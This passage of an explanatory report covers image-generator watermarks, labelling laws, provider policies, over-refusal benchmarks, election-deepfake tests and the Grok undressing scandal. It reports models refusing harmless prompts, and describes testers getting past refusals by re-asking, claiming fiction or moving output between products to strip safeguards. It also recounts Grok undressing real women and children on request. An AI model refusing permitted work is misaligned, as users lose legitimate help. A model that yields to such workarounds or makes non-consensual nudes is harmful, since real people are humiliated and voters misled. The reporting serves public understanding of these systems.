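| 44 | about 0.8 | 47% |

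Fernandez and colleagues measured a smaller loss. When they cut false alarms from one in a million to one in a billion, detection of pictures cropped to a tenth of their size fell from about 90% to 84%. Damage is probably less even in practice than in the example, with most pictures keeping nearly all their bits and a few losing many. At the stricter setting, the detector caught 99% of unedited pictures and 65% of those that had been cropped, brightened and compressed.

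Even the loosest threshold in the table compares well with forensic software, which looks for traces that generators leave by accident. The best such method Fernandez and colleagues knew of caught half of generated pictures while wrongly flagging one real picture in a hundred, or 10 million per billion.

The same bits can identify a user if each user's copy of the model has its own signature. The detector then compares a picture with every signature, and each comparison adds a chance of a false match. To keep the overall risk under one in a million, the threshold must rise from 41 matching bits for one signature to 44 for 1,000. With 100,000 users, Fernandez and colleagues estimated that they could identify the right user for 98% of unedited pictures and 40% of heavily edited ones.

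This kind of tracing would help a depicted person more than a general "made with AI" label because it points to whoever made the picture. But each signature needs its own decoder, and *METR* (2024), which describes a rival watermark, judged this unworkable for services with millions of users. At a minute each, a million decoders would take one processor almost two years. A hosted provider can instead look for the user in its own records, if it has kept them and can match the picture to them.

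### SynthID

Google's SynthID, introduced in 2023, is the most widely used image watermark whose scale is public. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues explain in *SynthID-Image* (2025) that an encoder network adds the mark after the image model has finished, and a matching decoder checks for it later. Fernandez and colleagues wanted to avoid this arrangement, but it suits a company that runs its models on its own servers, because users can't skip the encoder. It also works with any image model, so Google doesn't have to retrain anything when it releases a new one.

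Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between picture quality, resistance to editing and message length. A stronger signal survives more editing but is more likely to show, and a longer message is harder to hide and recover. In practice, picture quality limits the other two. They write that watermarking "can be an afterthought" in the competition to make better pictures, so product teams will accept only a mark that does no visible damage. They also aimed to add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate a picture.

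Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the version of SynthID Google offers to partners caught 99.72% of marked pictures in Google's tests across difficult edits, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. The tests used a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would mean a million false alarms in a billion unmarked pictures. A detector for the whole internet would need a much stricter setting and would miss more marks. In a small outside test by NewsGuard, Gemini recognised all five of its own pictures after the visible mark was gone.

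No watermark survives every edit or resists every determined attacker. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try instead to make attacks harder, partly by limiting how often outsiders can query the detector.

### Which companies mark their images

Google said it had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 (Tarre, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, 2026). By October the figure was more than 180 billion (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). Much of the growth came after OpenAI, Google's largest competitor in this market, adopted the same watermark in May.

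| Company | Hidden marks on images | Where the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | C2PA record and SynthID | Google's detector, Gemini, Chrome |
| OpenAI | C2PA record and SynthID | OpenAI's own tool, Google's detector |
| Nvidia and Kakao | SynthID | Google's detector |
| Meta | A simpler, unsigned metadata tag (as of March 2026) | Meta's own detector |

Google opened its detector to everyone in early October 2026. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that the detector will "soon" cover Apple's models too. Some large competitors now share a detector, but no single detector covers every generator. OpenAI says its tool is designed only for content that its products have processed.

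The laws discussed below have pushed more companies to offer detectors, with mixed results. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 providers of image, video and audio tools, including Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral and Grok. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised every image from its own generator.

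A watermark detector's positive result is much more informative than a negative one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 uploads come from AI generators, that half of those have a watermark, and that the detector finds 90 of the 100 marks. A positive result is then almost certainly correct. But 110 of the 910 pictures with no detected mark still came from a generator, so a negative result lowers the chance that a picture is artificial only from 20% to about 12%. According to Rijo, Google's portal warns that a missing watermark does not rule out AI.

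A check that finds no watermark is even weaker evidence that a nude image is real, because people who make fake nudes can choose tools that add no mark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many image tools have little incentive to adopt these standards.

### Labels on social platforms

Few people will upload a picture to a detector before believing it, so a hidden mark helps most viewers only if the platform reads it and shows a label. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such material. The platforms labelled 169 (33%). A Washington Post test that month, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found that none of the platforms it tried kept the Content Credentials on a video. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, in a description they had to click to see.

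Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

| Platform | Share labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

One problem is that companies write their labels in different formats. Meta's image tool used a tag from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of the tagged images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

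Incompatible formats are only part of the explanation. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that some platforms read the C2PA record for internal purposes but don't show it to users. A platform can use the record to rank or moderate artificial posts, but it may lose users' attention if it shows them the label. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide for advertisers, cites experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which emotional posts labelled as AI-generated drew much less emotional engagement than identical posts labelled as human-made. If the same is true in real feeds, both platforms and the people who post on them have a reason to keep labels discreet.

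### Who gains and who pays

Viewers gain the most from watermarks and labels, which make them less likely to mistake an invented scene for a photograph. Platforms can sort uploads more cheaply. People depicted in a fake picture gain some evidence that it is fake and may learn which company to complain to.

Providers benefit from watermarks too. They can check whether a disputed picture came from their tool. Microsoft was unable to confirm this for the Taylor Swift images. Providers can also use detectors to keep AI pictures out of their training data. Gowal and colleagues expect this to be one of the large-scale uses of such detectors, along with social media and web search.

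Evidence of an image's origin can also hurt the provider. A watermark that links a fake nude to a company's generator could help the victim's lawyers, and it makes it harder for the company to deny its part in the harm. This gives careful providers more reason to block such images, but it also gives less careful providers a reason not to add watermarks.

Users mostly object to marks they can see. A user of Google's video tool Omni wrote on the company's developer forum that the invisible watermark did not matter but that the logo made the output useless for anything from Instagram to film (*Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*). In another post, *Regression*, a user complained that when they turned marked images into video, the software animated the sparkle mark as if it were an object in the scene.

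Google first removed the visible mark, a sparkle, for subscribers to Ultra, its most expensive plan, when it launched the image model Nano Banana Pro in November 2025. It kept the mark for everyone else. Google said that professionals need a "clean visual canvas", as eWeek's *Google Launches Nano Banana Pro* reports. Ultra cost 250 dollars a month, compared with 20 for the Pro plan, according to HotHardware's *Google Unveils Nano Banana Pro AI Model*. The difference also paid for other things, so it doesn't show how much an unmarked image is worth to a customer. OpenAI had a similar arrangement for video, and in *SORA*, a thread on its forum, one customer suspected that the visible mark was there to sell the plan without it.

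Selling exemptions makes the visible mark less reliable for everyone. Viewers who have learned to look for a sparkle may trust a picture more when it has none, so someone who wants to deceive them can make a more convincing fake by paying 250 dollars for an Ultra subscription. The invisible mark remained on Ultra subscribers' pictures, but few viewers would check for it.

On 14 August 2026 Google let all Gemini users turn off the visible watermark, except in countries such as China where the law requires it. A Google executive called the change a "papercut fixed", according to TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026). Images from ChatGPT already had no visible mark, so Google had been asking its customers to accept one that a major competitor did not impose. Google said in a post quoted by Android Authority (2026) that SynthID and the C2PA record stay on every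 picture.

This is reasonable evidence that visible marks annoy customers, although nobody involved has published figures on how many leave because of them. The forum posts come from a few people, and an annoyed customer may stay anyway. Google's decision is stronger evidence because Google can see how its subscribers behave. Invisible marks seem to be much less of a problem for providers, which helps explain why Google and OpenAI put them on everything while making the visible mark optional or leaving it out. This serves viewers less well, because a hidden mark warns them only if a platform displays a label or they check the image themselves.

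### Labelling laws

A provider that marks its pictures voluntarily risks losing customers to one that does not. A law that requires both to mark their pictures removes that disadvantage. By December 2026 the European Union, California and China all had such laws.

| Place | Who has to act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Online platforms | Review and label AI content | September 2025 |
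| EU | Organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
| EU | Providers | Make output detectable as AI-generated | 2 December 2026 |
| California | Providers | Add hidden marks and offer a free checking tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Large online platforms | Detect and show provenance data | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Sites that host generators | Stop knowingly offering systems without the required marks | 1 January 2027 |
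| California | Makers of cameras and recorders | Let users add provenance data to what they capture | 1 January 2028 |

The EU duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. They apply whatever a system's risk level under the Act, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. An amendment in July 2026 left most of Article 50 on schedule but gave providers four more months to meet the marking duty, according to Usercentrics. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that nobody has to label content published before the rules applied. The Act's duty to disclose deepfakes does not cover people acting privately, so it doesn't apply to a teenager who makes a fake picture of a classmate.

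A voluntary code of practice adds detail, and 82 companies and organisations had signed its section on marking by August. Indicator reports that they agreed to build a public detector. Google announced in July that it was signing (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

California's law originally covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. It required a hidden mark identifying the picture, the system and version that made it, and the date, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Providers also had to offer a visible mark, but users could decline it, so Google's new switch was compatible with that rule. On 30 September the state enacted an amendment, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. It removed the million-user threshold and rewrote the duties on detection and provenance, according to Morrison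 Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Drafts of the amendment dropped the duty to offer a visible mark.

The penalty in California is 5,000 dollars per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court treated a missing detector as one violation a day, a year without one would cost about 1.8 million dollars. That could ruin a small company but would be negligible for a very large one. Only state authorities can sue, so a person depicted in a fake that lacks the required mark has to persuade them to act.

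For open models, the rule for hosting sites may matter most. It applies to sites where people download generators, so a company that wants wide distribution has a new reason to build its watermark into the weights, much as Stable Signature did. The word "knowingly" limits the rule's effect, because a site with a huge number of uploads can plausibly say it did not know that a hobbyist's variant had lost its watermark. The rule also does nothing about copies already on home computers.

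According to Indicator, China puts more of the burden on platforms by requiring them to examine content from any source. This can catch images whose makers added no mark, but platforms then have to rely on forensic software, which can only estimate whether an image is AI-generated and has much higher error rates. China also requires visible marks, so providers there cannot compete by leaving them out.

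### Labelled intimate images

*SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis of the bill by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists non-consensual deepfake pornography first among the harms of undisclosed AI content, ahead of scams and political disinformation. Labels are better suited to scams and disinformation. A scam or a fake photograph of a politician works only if people believe it, so a label that viewers see and trust removes most of its effect.

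A fake nude of a real woman can humiliate her even if every viewer knows that it was made with AI. Her classmates or colleagues still see a sexual picture with her face, and they can save it, share it or use it to threaten her. The label may spare her from having to convince an employer that she never posed for the picture, but it does not give her back any control over who sees it or show whether she consented. The EU's separate ban on nudification systems, which also took effect on 2 December 2026, targets the making of such pictures.

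A platform could use hidden watermarks to find AI images and then check those for nudity and real faces, which would protect the woman pictured more than a caption labeling the image as AI-generated. It would still miss images from nudification sites and altered open models that add no watermark. A large provider's watermark on a nude image of a real person is evidence that the provider's filters let the image through.

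## 2025 and 2026: large providers permit more

A user may get a fake picture of a real person because a filter missed it or because the provider allows such pictures. OpenAI had tried to block its DALL·E models from generating any image of a public figure. On 25 March 2025, it added a new generator, built into its GPT-4o model, to ChatGPT and let users request images of adult politicians and celebrities by name.

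OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) presented the new model as a tool for "workhorse imagery", the everyday pictures that earlier generators handled badly. Refusals probably became a bigger problem as a result, because a teacher preparing a history lesson needs the picture more than someone playing with surreal landscapes does.

### OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o images

| Subject | Rule at launch |
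|---|---|
| Adult public figures | Allowed, unless the person opts out |
| Violence | Generally allowed in artistic or fictional settings; realistic gore still blocked in some contexts |
| Hateful symbols | Allowed for criticism, education or neutral use, but not in clear praise of extremists |
| Sexual images | Blocked, with extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes |
| Uploaded photographs of children | No editing |
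| The style of a living artist | Refused when the user asks for it |

OpenAI called its approach to public figures "more fine-grained" than the old ban and said it would allow educational, historical, satirical and political pictures. In a blog post, Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, gave the more general reason that employees of AI laboratories "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create (quoted in CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*, 2025).

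That argument is good when a picture affects only the person who asks for it. It is weaker when the picture shows someone else, such as a politician in handcuffs, because an employee who permits the picture sides with the user against the person shown.

The opt-out is only a partial remedy for the politician, because he has to know about it and fill in a form, and the pictures are allowed until he does. OpenAI offered the opt-out only to public figures. It admitted that users might bully people in ways that only the target would recognise, and said that anyone could report abuse through its help centre. Private people are therefore protected against such pictures only after someone has made them.

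OpenAI kept several safeguards on image generation. The chat model can refuse a request, classifiers can block the prompt or an uploaded photograph, and a separate model trained to reason about the rules checks the finished picture. OpenAI sets tighter limits for users it believes are under 18.

The company tested these checks with and without refusals by the chat model. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is without those refusals. The last column divides the rise in wrongful refusals by the fall in unsafe results. This assumes that both are shares of the same set of conversations.

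| Test | Unsafe results | Wrongful refusals | Extra refusals per unsafe result avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic content, human testers | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% | 3.5 |
| Violent, abusive or hateful content, human testers | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% | 3.2 |
| All subjects, machine-written attacks | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% | about 12 |
| Prompts modelled on real use | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% | about 1 |

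The last two ratios are rough because they rest on very small differences. Still, three or four refusals seem few for preventing one sexual fake of a real person, but many for preventing one gory drawing of an invented one. OpenAI used the chat model's refusals in ChatGPT despite this drawback. It drew the prompts for the bottom row from its safety categories, so the 7.1% there isn't the share of ordinary pictures that were unsafe.

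OpenAI also checked for the kind of mistake that had led Google to pause Gemini's pictures of people. It requested images of groups whose appearance is historically known, such as America's founding fathers, and measured how often the people drawn matched. GPT-4o scored 97% and DALL·E 3 scored 92%, so the more permissive model was also somewhat better at giving users what they meant.

OpenAI's image traffic grew about a hundredfold between November 2022 and September 2026. The new rules may have helped, but they arrived with photo editing, realistic output and reliable text in images, any of which could have attracted users without a policy change.

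### How often generators refuse harmless requests

The best evidence for loosening the rules comes from tests of over-blocking. Cheng, Huang and colleagues built *OVERT* from harmless questions that text chatbots tend to refuse. They had Google's Gemini turn most of these into requests for pictures, wrote new requests for violence and discrimination, and removed any that looked dangerous. They then kept only those that another model, Chameleon, often refused. They ended up with 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories and a matching set of 1,785 harmful ones.

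DALL·E 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro refused one harmless prompt, for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated an image for it.

The researchers ran a sample of 1,800 harmless prompts and the full harmful set. They used fewer prompts for ChatGPT because they had to enter those by hand. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three AI judges rated the picture harmless.

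| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 for software developers | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

These rates are far above anything an ordinary user would meet, because the researchers selected prompts that were likely to trigger a refusal. The comparison between systems is more useful. Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between over-blocking and safety, where 1 would mean that the two always put the results in the same order. The formula is

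$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of items ranked and $d_i$ is the gap between an item's two ranks. Applied only to the five averages in the table, it gives 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

The main exception is the developers' version of DALL·E 3. It refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and still handled more of the harmful ones safely. Cheng and colleagues credit its text filter, which uses a language model to judge what a request means. A better filter can reduce both kinds of mistake, as it did in OpenAI's earlier work on its nudity classifier.

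ChatGPT ran the same image model as the service for developers but refused almost three times as many harmless prompts. The researchers suspect that OpenAI applied stricter settings to ChatGPT because it has a broader audience. If they are right, many of the limits that ChatGPT's users attributed to the model came from a business decision by OpenAI.

Some refusals did not improve safety. In the illegal activities category, ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones. At least one system rejected a video-game scene about planning heroin routes but accepted a realistic scene of people planning them in a warehouse. A filter that reacts to "heroin" and "smuggling" in one sentence but misses them in another does not reliably protect anyone, and the game designer cannot tell what went wrong.

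Providers could rewrite a prompt instead of refusing it. When the researchers had Gemini rephrase the harmless prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%. But people who compared the two versions found that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so many users would have got a picture of something they hadn't asked for.

Newer tests show that providers have diverged in how often they return an image. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated pictures, found that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 18 requests, or 0.3%. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2% of requests overall, with higher rates for prompts about race (44.0%) and religion (29.9%). It refused a neutral prompt about Bangladesh's social environment toward women on all three attempts. Google may still be wary of these subjects after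 its trouble in 2024, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

Such refusals also distort measurements of bias. Nano Banana 2's average bias score covers only the prompts it answered, so a provider could improve a model's score by making it refuse the difficult ones.

Despite OpenAI's low refusal rate, GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital, according to *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories. The testers got past some tools' refusals by asking again, and past others by adding that the content was fictional, which people with bad intentions can also do.

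The case against over-blocking is therefore strong for the many pictures that depict no real person, such as a map of an invented hospital or a scene in a video game. Refusing to make them inconveniences the user and protects nobody from harm. Loosening the rules on real people is a separate decision, because it may harm someone other than the user or provider. In March 2025, OpenAI reduced over-blocking and loosened its rules on real people at the same time, but evidence for the first change is not evidence for the second.

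OpenAI published safety tests for its next major release, ChatGPT Images 2.5, in September 2026. It said it now judged the risk of real harmful output instead of matching pictures to a list of forbidden content. On prompts written to break its rules, the larger of the two new models showed users an unsafe picture 1.09% of the time, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor. For sexual content, the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, which is consistent with a drop from four pictures to one in a set of about 190. OpenAI says none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant.

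Sexual requests remained the main exception to the looser approach. The system blocked 89% of them, whereas 88% of prompts for hateful images produced a harmless image instead. OpenAI's 2025 document gave a rate for wrongful refusals, but the 2026 one does not, so customers can see the company's progress only in preventing harmful images.

### Fifteen public figures at a protest

In October 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six generators to show fifteen well-known people at the scene of a protest. CJR published the results:

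| Generator | Whom it would show |
|---|---|
| Grok | All fifteen |
| Meta AI | Everyone except Taylor Swift |
| ChatGPT | About half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York |
| Gemini | Several, including Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Swift |
| Sora, OpenAI's video app | Only people who had added their own likeness to the app |

Grok and Meta AI both accepted a request for an image of Zohran Mamdani, one of the mayoral candidates, but the people they drew did not look like him.

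Gemini had been among the most restrictive generators in the Tow Center's testing until Google released a new version that same month. Google began to permit more about half a year after OpenAI did. One would expect this order if each company feared losing customers to a more permissive rival, but Google may have had other reasons.

Meta's only refusal was for Swift, the target of sexual deepfakes in 2024. Meta seems to have protected the person most likely to cause it trouble, though a single name is weak evidence.

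ChatGPT lets users depict public figures unless they object, whereas Sora lets users depict a person only if that person has volunteered by making a "cameo" that others may use. OpenAI attributed the difference to the special risks of very realistic video and sound. Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, bypassed the stricter rule and made deepfakes with Sora within a day of its release.

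The Tow Center tested a fairly mild request. A picture of a senator at a protest could mislead voters or illustrate a joke, and the result is weak evidence of whether the same generator would make a fake nude of her. Politicians have also weakened the case for a ban by using these tools themselves. Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor released an ad with an AI-generated Cuomo driving a subway train. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted AI videos mocking Vance a year after signing a law against deceptive election deepfakes.

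### Fake election pictures in 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six image generators in the spring of 2026 and again in October, shortly before the American midterm elections. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, described the first round in the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The team asked chatbots for 100 prompts that would produce false evidence for familiar conspiracy theories. Most declined, but Grok wrote them, at first with a note that election disinformation was not on its list of forbidden activities.

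All six generators then made at least some deceptive pictures, such as a person stuffing ballots into a drop box. Norden was surprised by how much the tools added. They often included government seals and real officials that the user hadn't requested.

The team also found that a safeguard in one product could fail in another from the same company. ChatGPT's slower "thinking" version refused to make an incriminating government memo but offered one marked as fictional, from a "Department of Hypothetical Security". The researchers accepted, took the result to ChatGPT's fast version, and had it remove the mark and restore the real department's name.

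Differences between companies created a similar gap. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Runway, when asked for an image of someone tampering with postal ballots, drew the scene with ordinary letters. Gemini then replaced the letters with ballots, so getting around Runway's substitution took the user a minute or two.

By October, only ChatGPT had clearly improved. It now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, and its fast version no longer produced a realistic memo. Meta AI made a fake executive order restricting postal voting, which it had refused to do in April, although some of the text was garbled. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible mark, although the invisible watermark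 remained. The other three had changed little.

The title of Ahmed and Doyle (2026), *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, is stronger than these results support. One provider became stricter, one accepted a request it had previously refused, and Gemini's change was partly due to better pictures and the new rule on visible marks. The missing mark still matters, because the Brennan Center found that most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated pictures, even their own. A voter who asked a chatbot for help would often have received a confident wrong answer.

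A test by NewsGuard a few days later makes OpenAI's improvement look narrower. *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new generator produced false, disparaging pictures of midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In NewsGuard's 2024 test, OpenAI's DALL·E produced pictures supporting false news stories for only 2 of 20 prompts, compared with 9 for Midjourney and 16 for Grok. The two tests used different prompts, so the rise from 10% to 80% doesn't measure the change exactly.

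The two findings from October 2026 are consistent because the tests covered different subjects. The Brennan Center's prompts about fraud mostly concerned ballots and documents, which ChatGPT had begun to draw as cartoons. NewsGuard asked for images of named candidates, which OpenAI had allowed since March 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had found the opposite pattern in early 2024, when ChatGPT blocked all images of candidates but often produced false evidence about voting. Over two and a half years, OpenAI appears to have shifted its protection from candidates to the voting process.

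OpenAI's own figures do not show this. In its September 2026 test, the larger new model displayed an unsafe picture for 0.35% of the political prompts, which is consistent with one picture in about 280. OpenAI counted violations of its own rules, whereas NewsGuard counted pictures that could support a false story. When a provider permits more, its violation rate can fall even if the pictures stay the same.

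Norden suggested that interest in election fakes had weakened because a changed political climate had taken pressure off the large AI companies. Before the 2024 elections, these companies had signed a public agreement in Munich to protect voting. By August 2026, Norden could no longer find the agreement's website and had seen no recent reports on how the companies were keeping it. On this view, a fake image of a candidate had become less likely to cause a scandal for which anyone would hold the company responsible.

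### Characters with owners

Film studios can sue for damages rather than rely on scandal. The US Copyright Act lets the owner of a registered work claim 750 to 30,000 dollars for each work copied, without proving a loss, and up to 150,000 dollars if the copying was wilful. A studio that won the maximum for 100 works would receive 15 million dollars.

The award depends on the number of works, not the number of pictures, so a provider can remove much of the risk by blocking a list of well-known characters, as it can with well-known people. The list will miss prompts that describe a character without naming it, so *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) tests both direct prompts and indirect descriptions.

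Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI for copyright infringement in 2023. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. When OpenAI launched the Sora app at the end of that month, it expected owners of characters to opt out if they did not want their characters used. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders control closer to the opt-in that Sora already gave real people over the use of their likeness.

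The defaults in OpenAI's products at that time differed a good deal:

| Who or what appears | Default | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Adult public figure in ChatGPT | Allowed | The person, by opting out |
| Private adult in an uploaded photograph in ChatGPT | Allowed within the content rules | The person, by reporting abuse afterwards |
| Living artist's style in ChatGPT | Refused | Nobody |
| Real person in Sora | Refused | The person, by opting in |
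| Studio's character in Sora | At first allowed, then a promised move towards permission | At first the studio, by objecting |

Copyright law cannot explain all of this, because it generally doesn't protect a style. OpenAI still refused to imitate the styles of living artists, and said it was responding to concerns in the creative community. Organised complaints can evidently have an effect without a strong legal claim, but people whose photographs are uploaded by strangers have no comparable organisation.

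Measured refusals complicate the idea that providers protect studios first. The figures below come from the harmful prompts in *OVERT*:

| System | Copyright prompts refused | Personal-privacy prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| DALL·E 3 for software developers | 34.5% | 55.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 14.5% | 58.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0% | 0% |

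Three of the five systems refused privacy prompts much more often. However, that category covers sensitive information about individuals in general, and every prompt was text. The test therefore did not measure how the systems respond when someone uploads a photograph of a colleague, which is when private people are most exposed.

Refusing to depict a character is also technically easier than recognising private people. A provider can learn what a cartoon mouse looks like from public pictures and check every output for it. It would need to store the face of every private person who objects and compare it with each upload, which many people who want privacy would also dislike. A rule about what the edit does, such as a ban on undressing anyone in a photograph, protects them better because the provider can enforce it without knowing who they are. But the users it refuses will probably complain,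 and no studio is threatening to sue if it allows these edits.

The guardrails study covers superheroes and villains, comic characters, video-game characters, logos and real-life celebrities. It includes celebrities as valuable property, like the characters and logos. A private person's face has little commercial value, so a test like this would be unlikely to include it.

### Pictures that platforms add unasked

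*From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images are freaking people out* (Foley, August 2026) described users' complaints that platforms had generated or edited photographs without their consent. Arguments about over-blocking are based on the opposite case, in which a user wants a picture and the company blocks it.

Most of the safeguards described so far don't prevent this. A prompt filter has no user request to inspect. An output classifier will pass a flattering portrait, since the image breaks no rule and is unwanted only because the person never agreed to the edit.

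Platforms add automatic enhancement deliberately, perhaps because polished pictures hold attention or help to sell things, whereas the topless portrait of a woman who asked for sportswear was a defect. If the enhancement works as designed, complaints are the only sign that anything is wrong, and the platform can weigh them against whatever it gains from everyone who did not notice.

People on dating services usually upload photos of themselves, and an altered face could make them seem dishonest to a match. It also misleads the match, who didn't use an image generator.

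A platform could ask users before it changes a photograph, and those who like the feature could accept with one tap. The platform would lose the pictures of everyone who declined or ignored the question, which is probably why a company might prefer to turn the feature on for everyone. Jang's objection to employees deciding what people may create applies more strongly here than it did to refusals, because here the employees have decided what to create in someone else's name.

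## The Grok undressing scandal and its aftermath

In the Tow Center's October 2025 test, Grok was the only generator that produced images of all fifteen public figures at a protest. By the end of that December, strangers were using it to undress women and some children in photographs they had found on X. Elon Musk's company xAI both made Grok and owned X, so the same people decided what Grok would generate, who could use it and where its images appeared.

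### Spicy mode, public replies and free access

xAI added a "spicy" mode to Grok in August 2025 for sexual content, according to TechSpot. Such a mode need not hurt anyone if users stick to invented adults. Musk later described the American rule in those terms: with the adult setting on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as an R-rated film does. But once a model can draw nudity on request, only the checks around it keep real people out of those pictures.

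Grok also edited photographs in public. A user could reply "put her in a bikini" to a photograph on X, and Grok's account would post the altered picture in the same conversation. Examples surfaced as early as May 2025. In December xAI built its editing tools into X and opened them to anyone with an account. Someone who uses a nudification website has to find the site, upload the photograph and then spread the result, whereas X had the photograph, the tool and the audience in one place, and the edit was free. The woman in the photograph might well see the result, and other users would see it too and could copy the request.

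On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many. The trend had begun slightly earlier, so Musk's posts cannot explain all of the rise, but users could see that the owner of X found it funny.

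### What former employees told the Washington Post

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, February 2026) describes the decisions that led up to the scandal, based on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymous. After leaving a US government role in May 2025, Musk pressed xAI's staff to make Grok more popular and championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend conversing with the chatbot. This measure includes time spent having Grok undress a colleague as well as time spent asking it about history.

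Sexual material was part of the push. xAI released flirtatious AI companions and instructed one of them to be jealous and "always a little horny". The company had originally advised several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. By summer 2025 it had dropped this precaution. One person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to undress someone and gave an informal estimate that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

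For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Its work included guarding against dangers as serious as cyberweapons. X's own safety staff repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people said these staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December, the month the editing tools became available to everyone on X.

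X's existing filters were a poor substitute because they typically caught child abuse images by matching them against databases of known ones, as Thiel had done with LAION-5B. A newly generated Grok image would not be in those databases. Thiel told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok was "completely unlike how any other image altering (AI) service works".

Musk, xAI and X did not answer the newspaper's questions. Former employees may have grievances, and the three departures may have had nothing to do with image editing. But there is also public evidence that xAI had warning. In June 2025 a post on X about Grok's edits of women's photographs drew more than 27 million views, six months before the company made editing available to everyone.

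### xAI's defence

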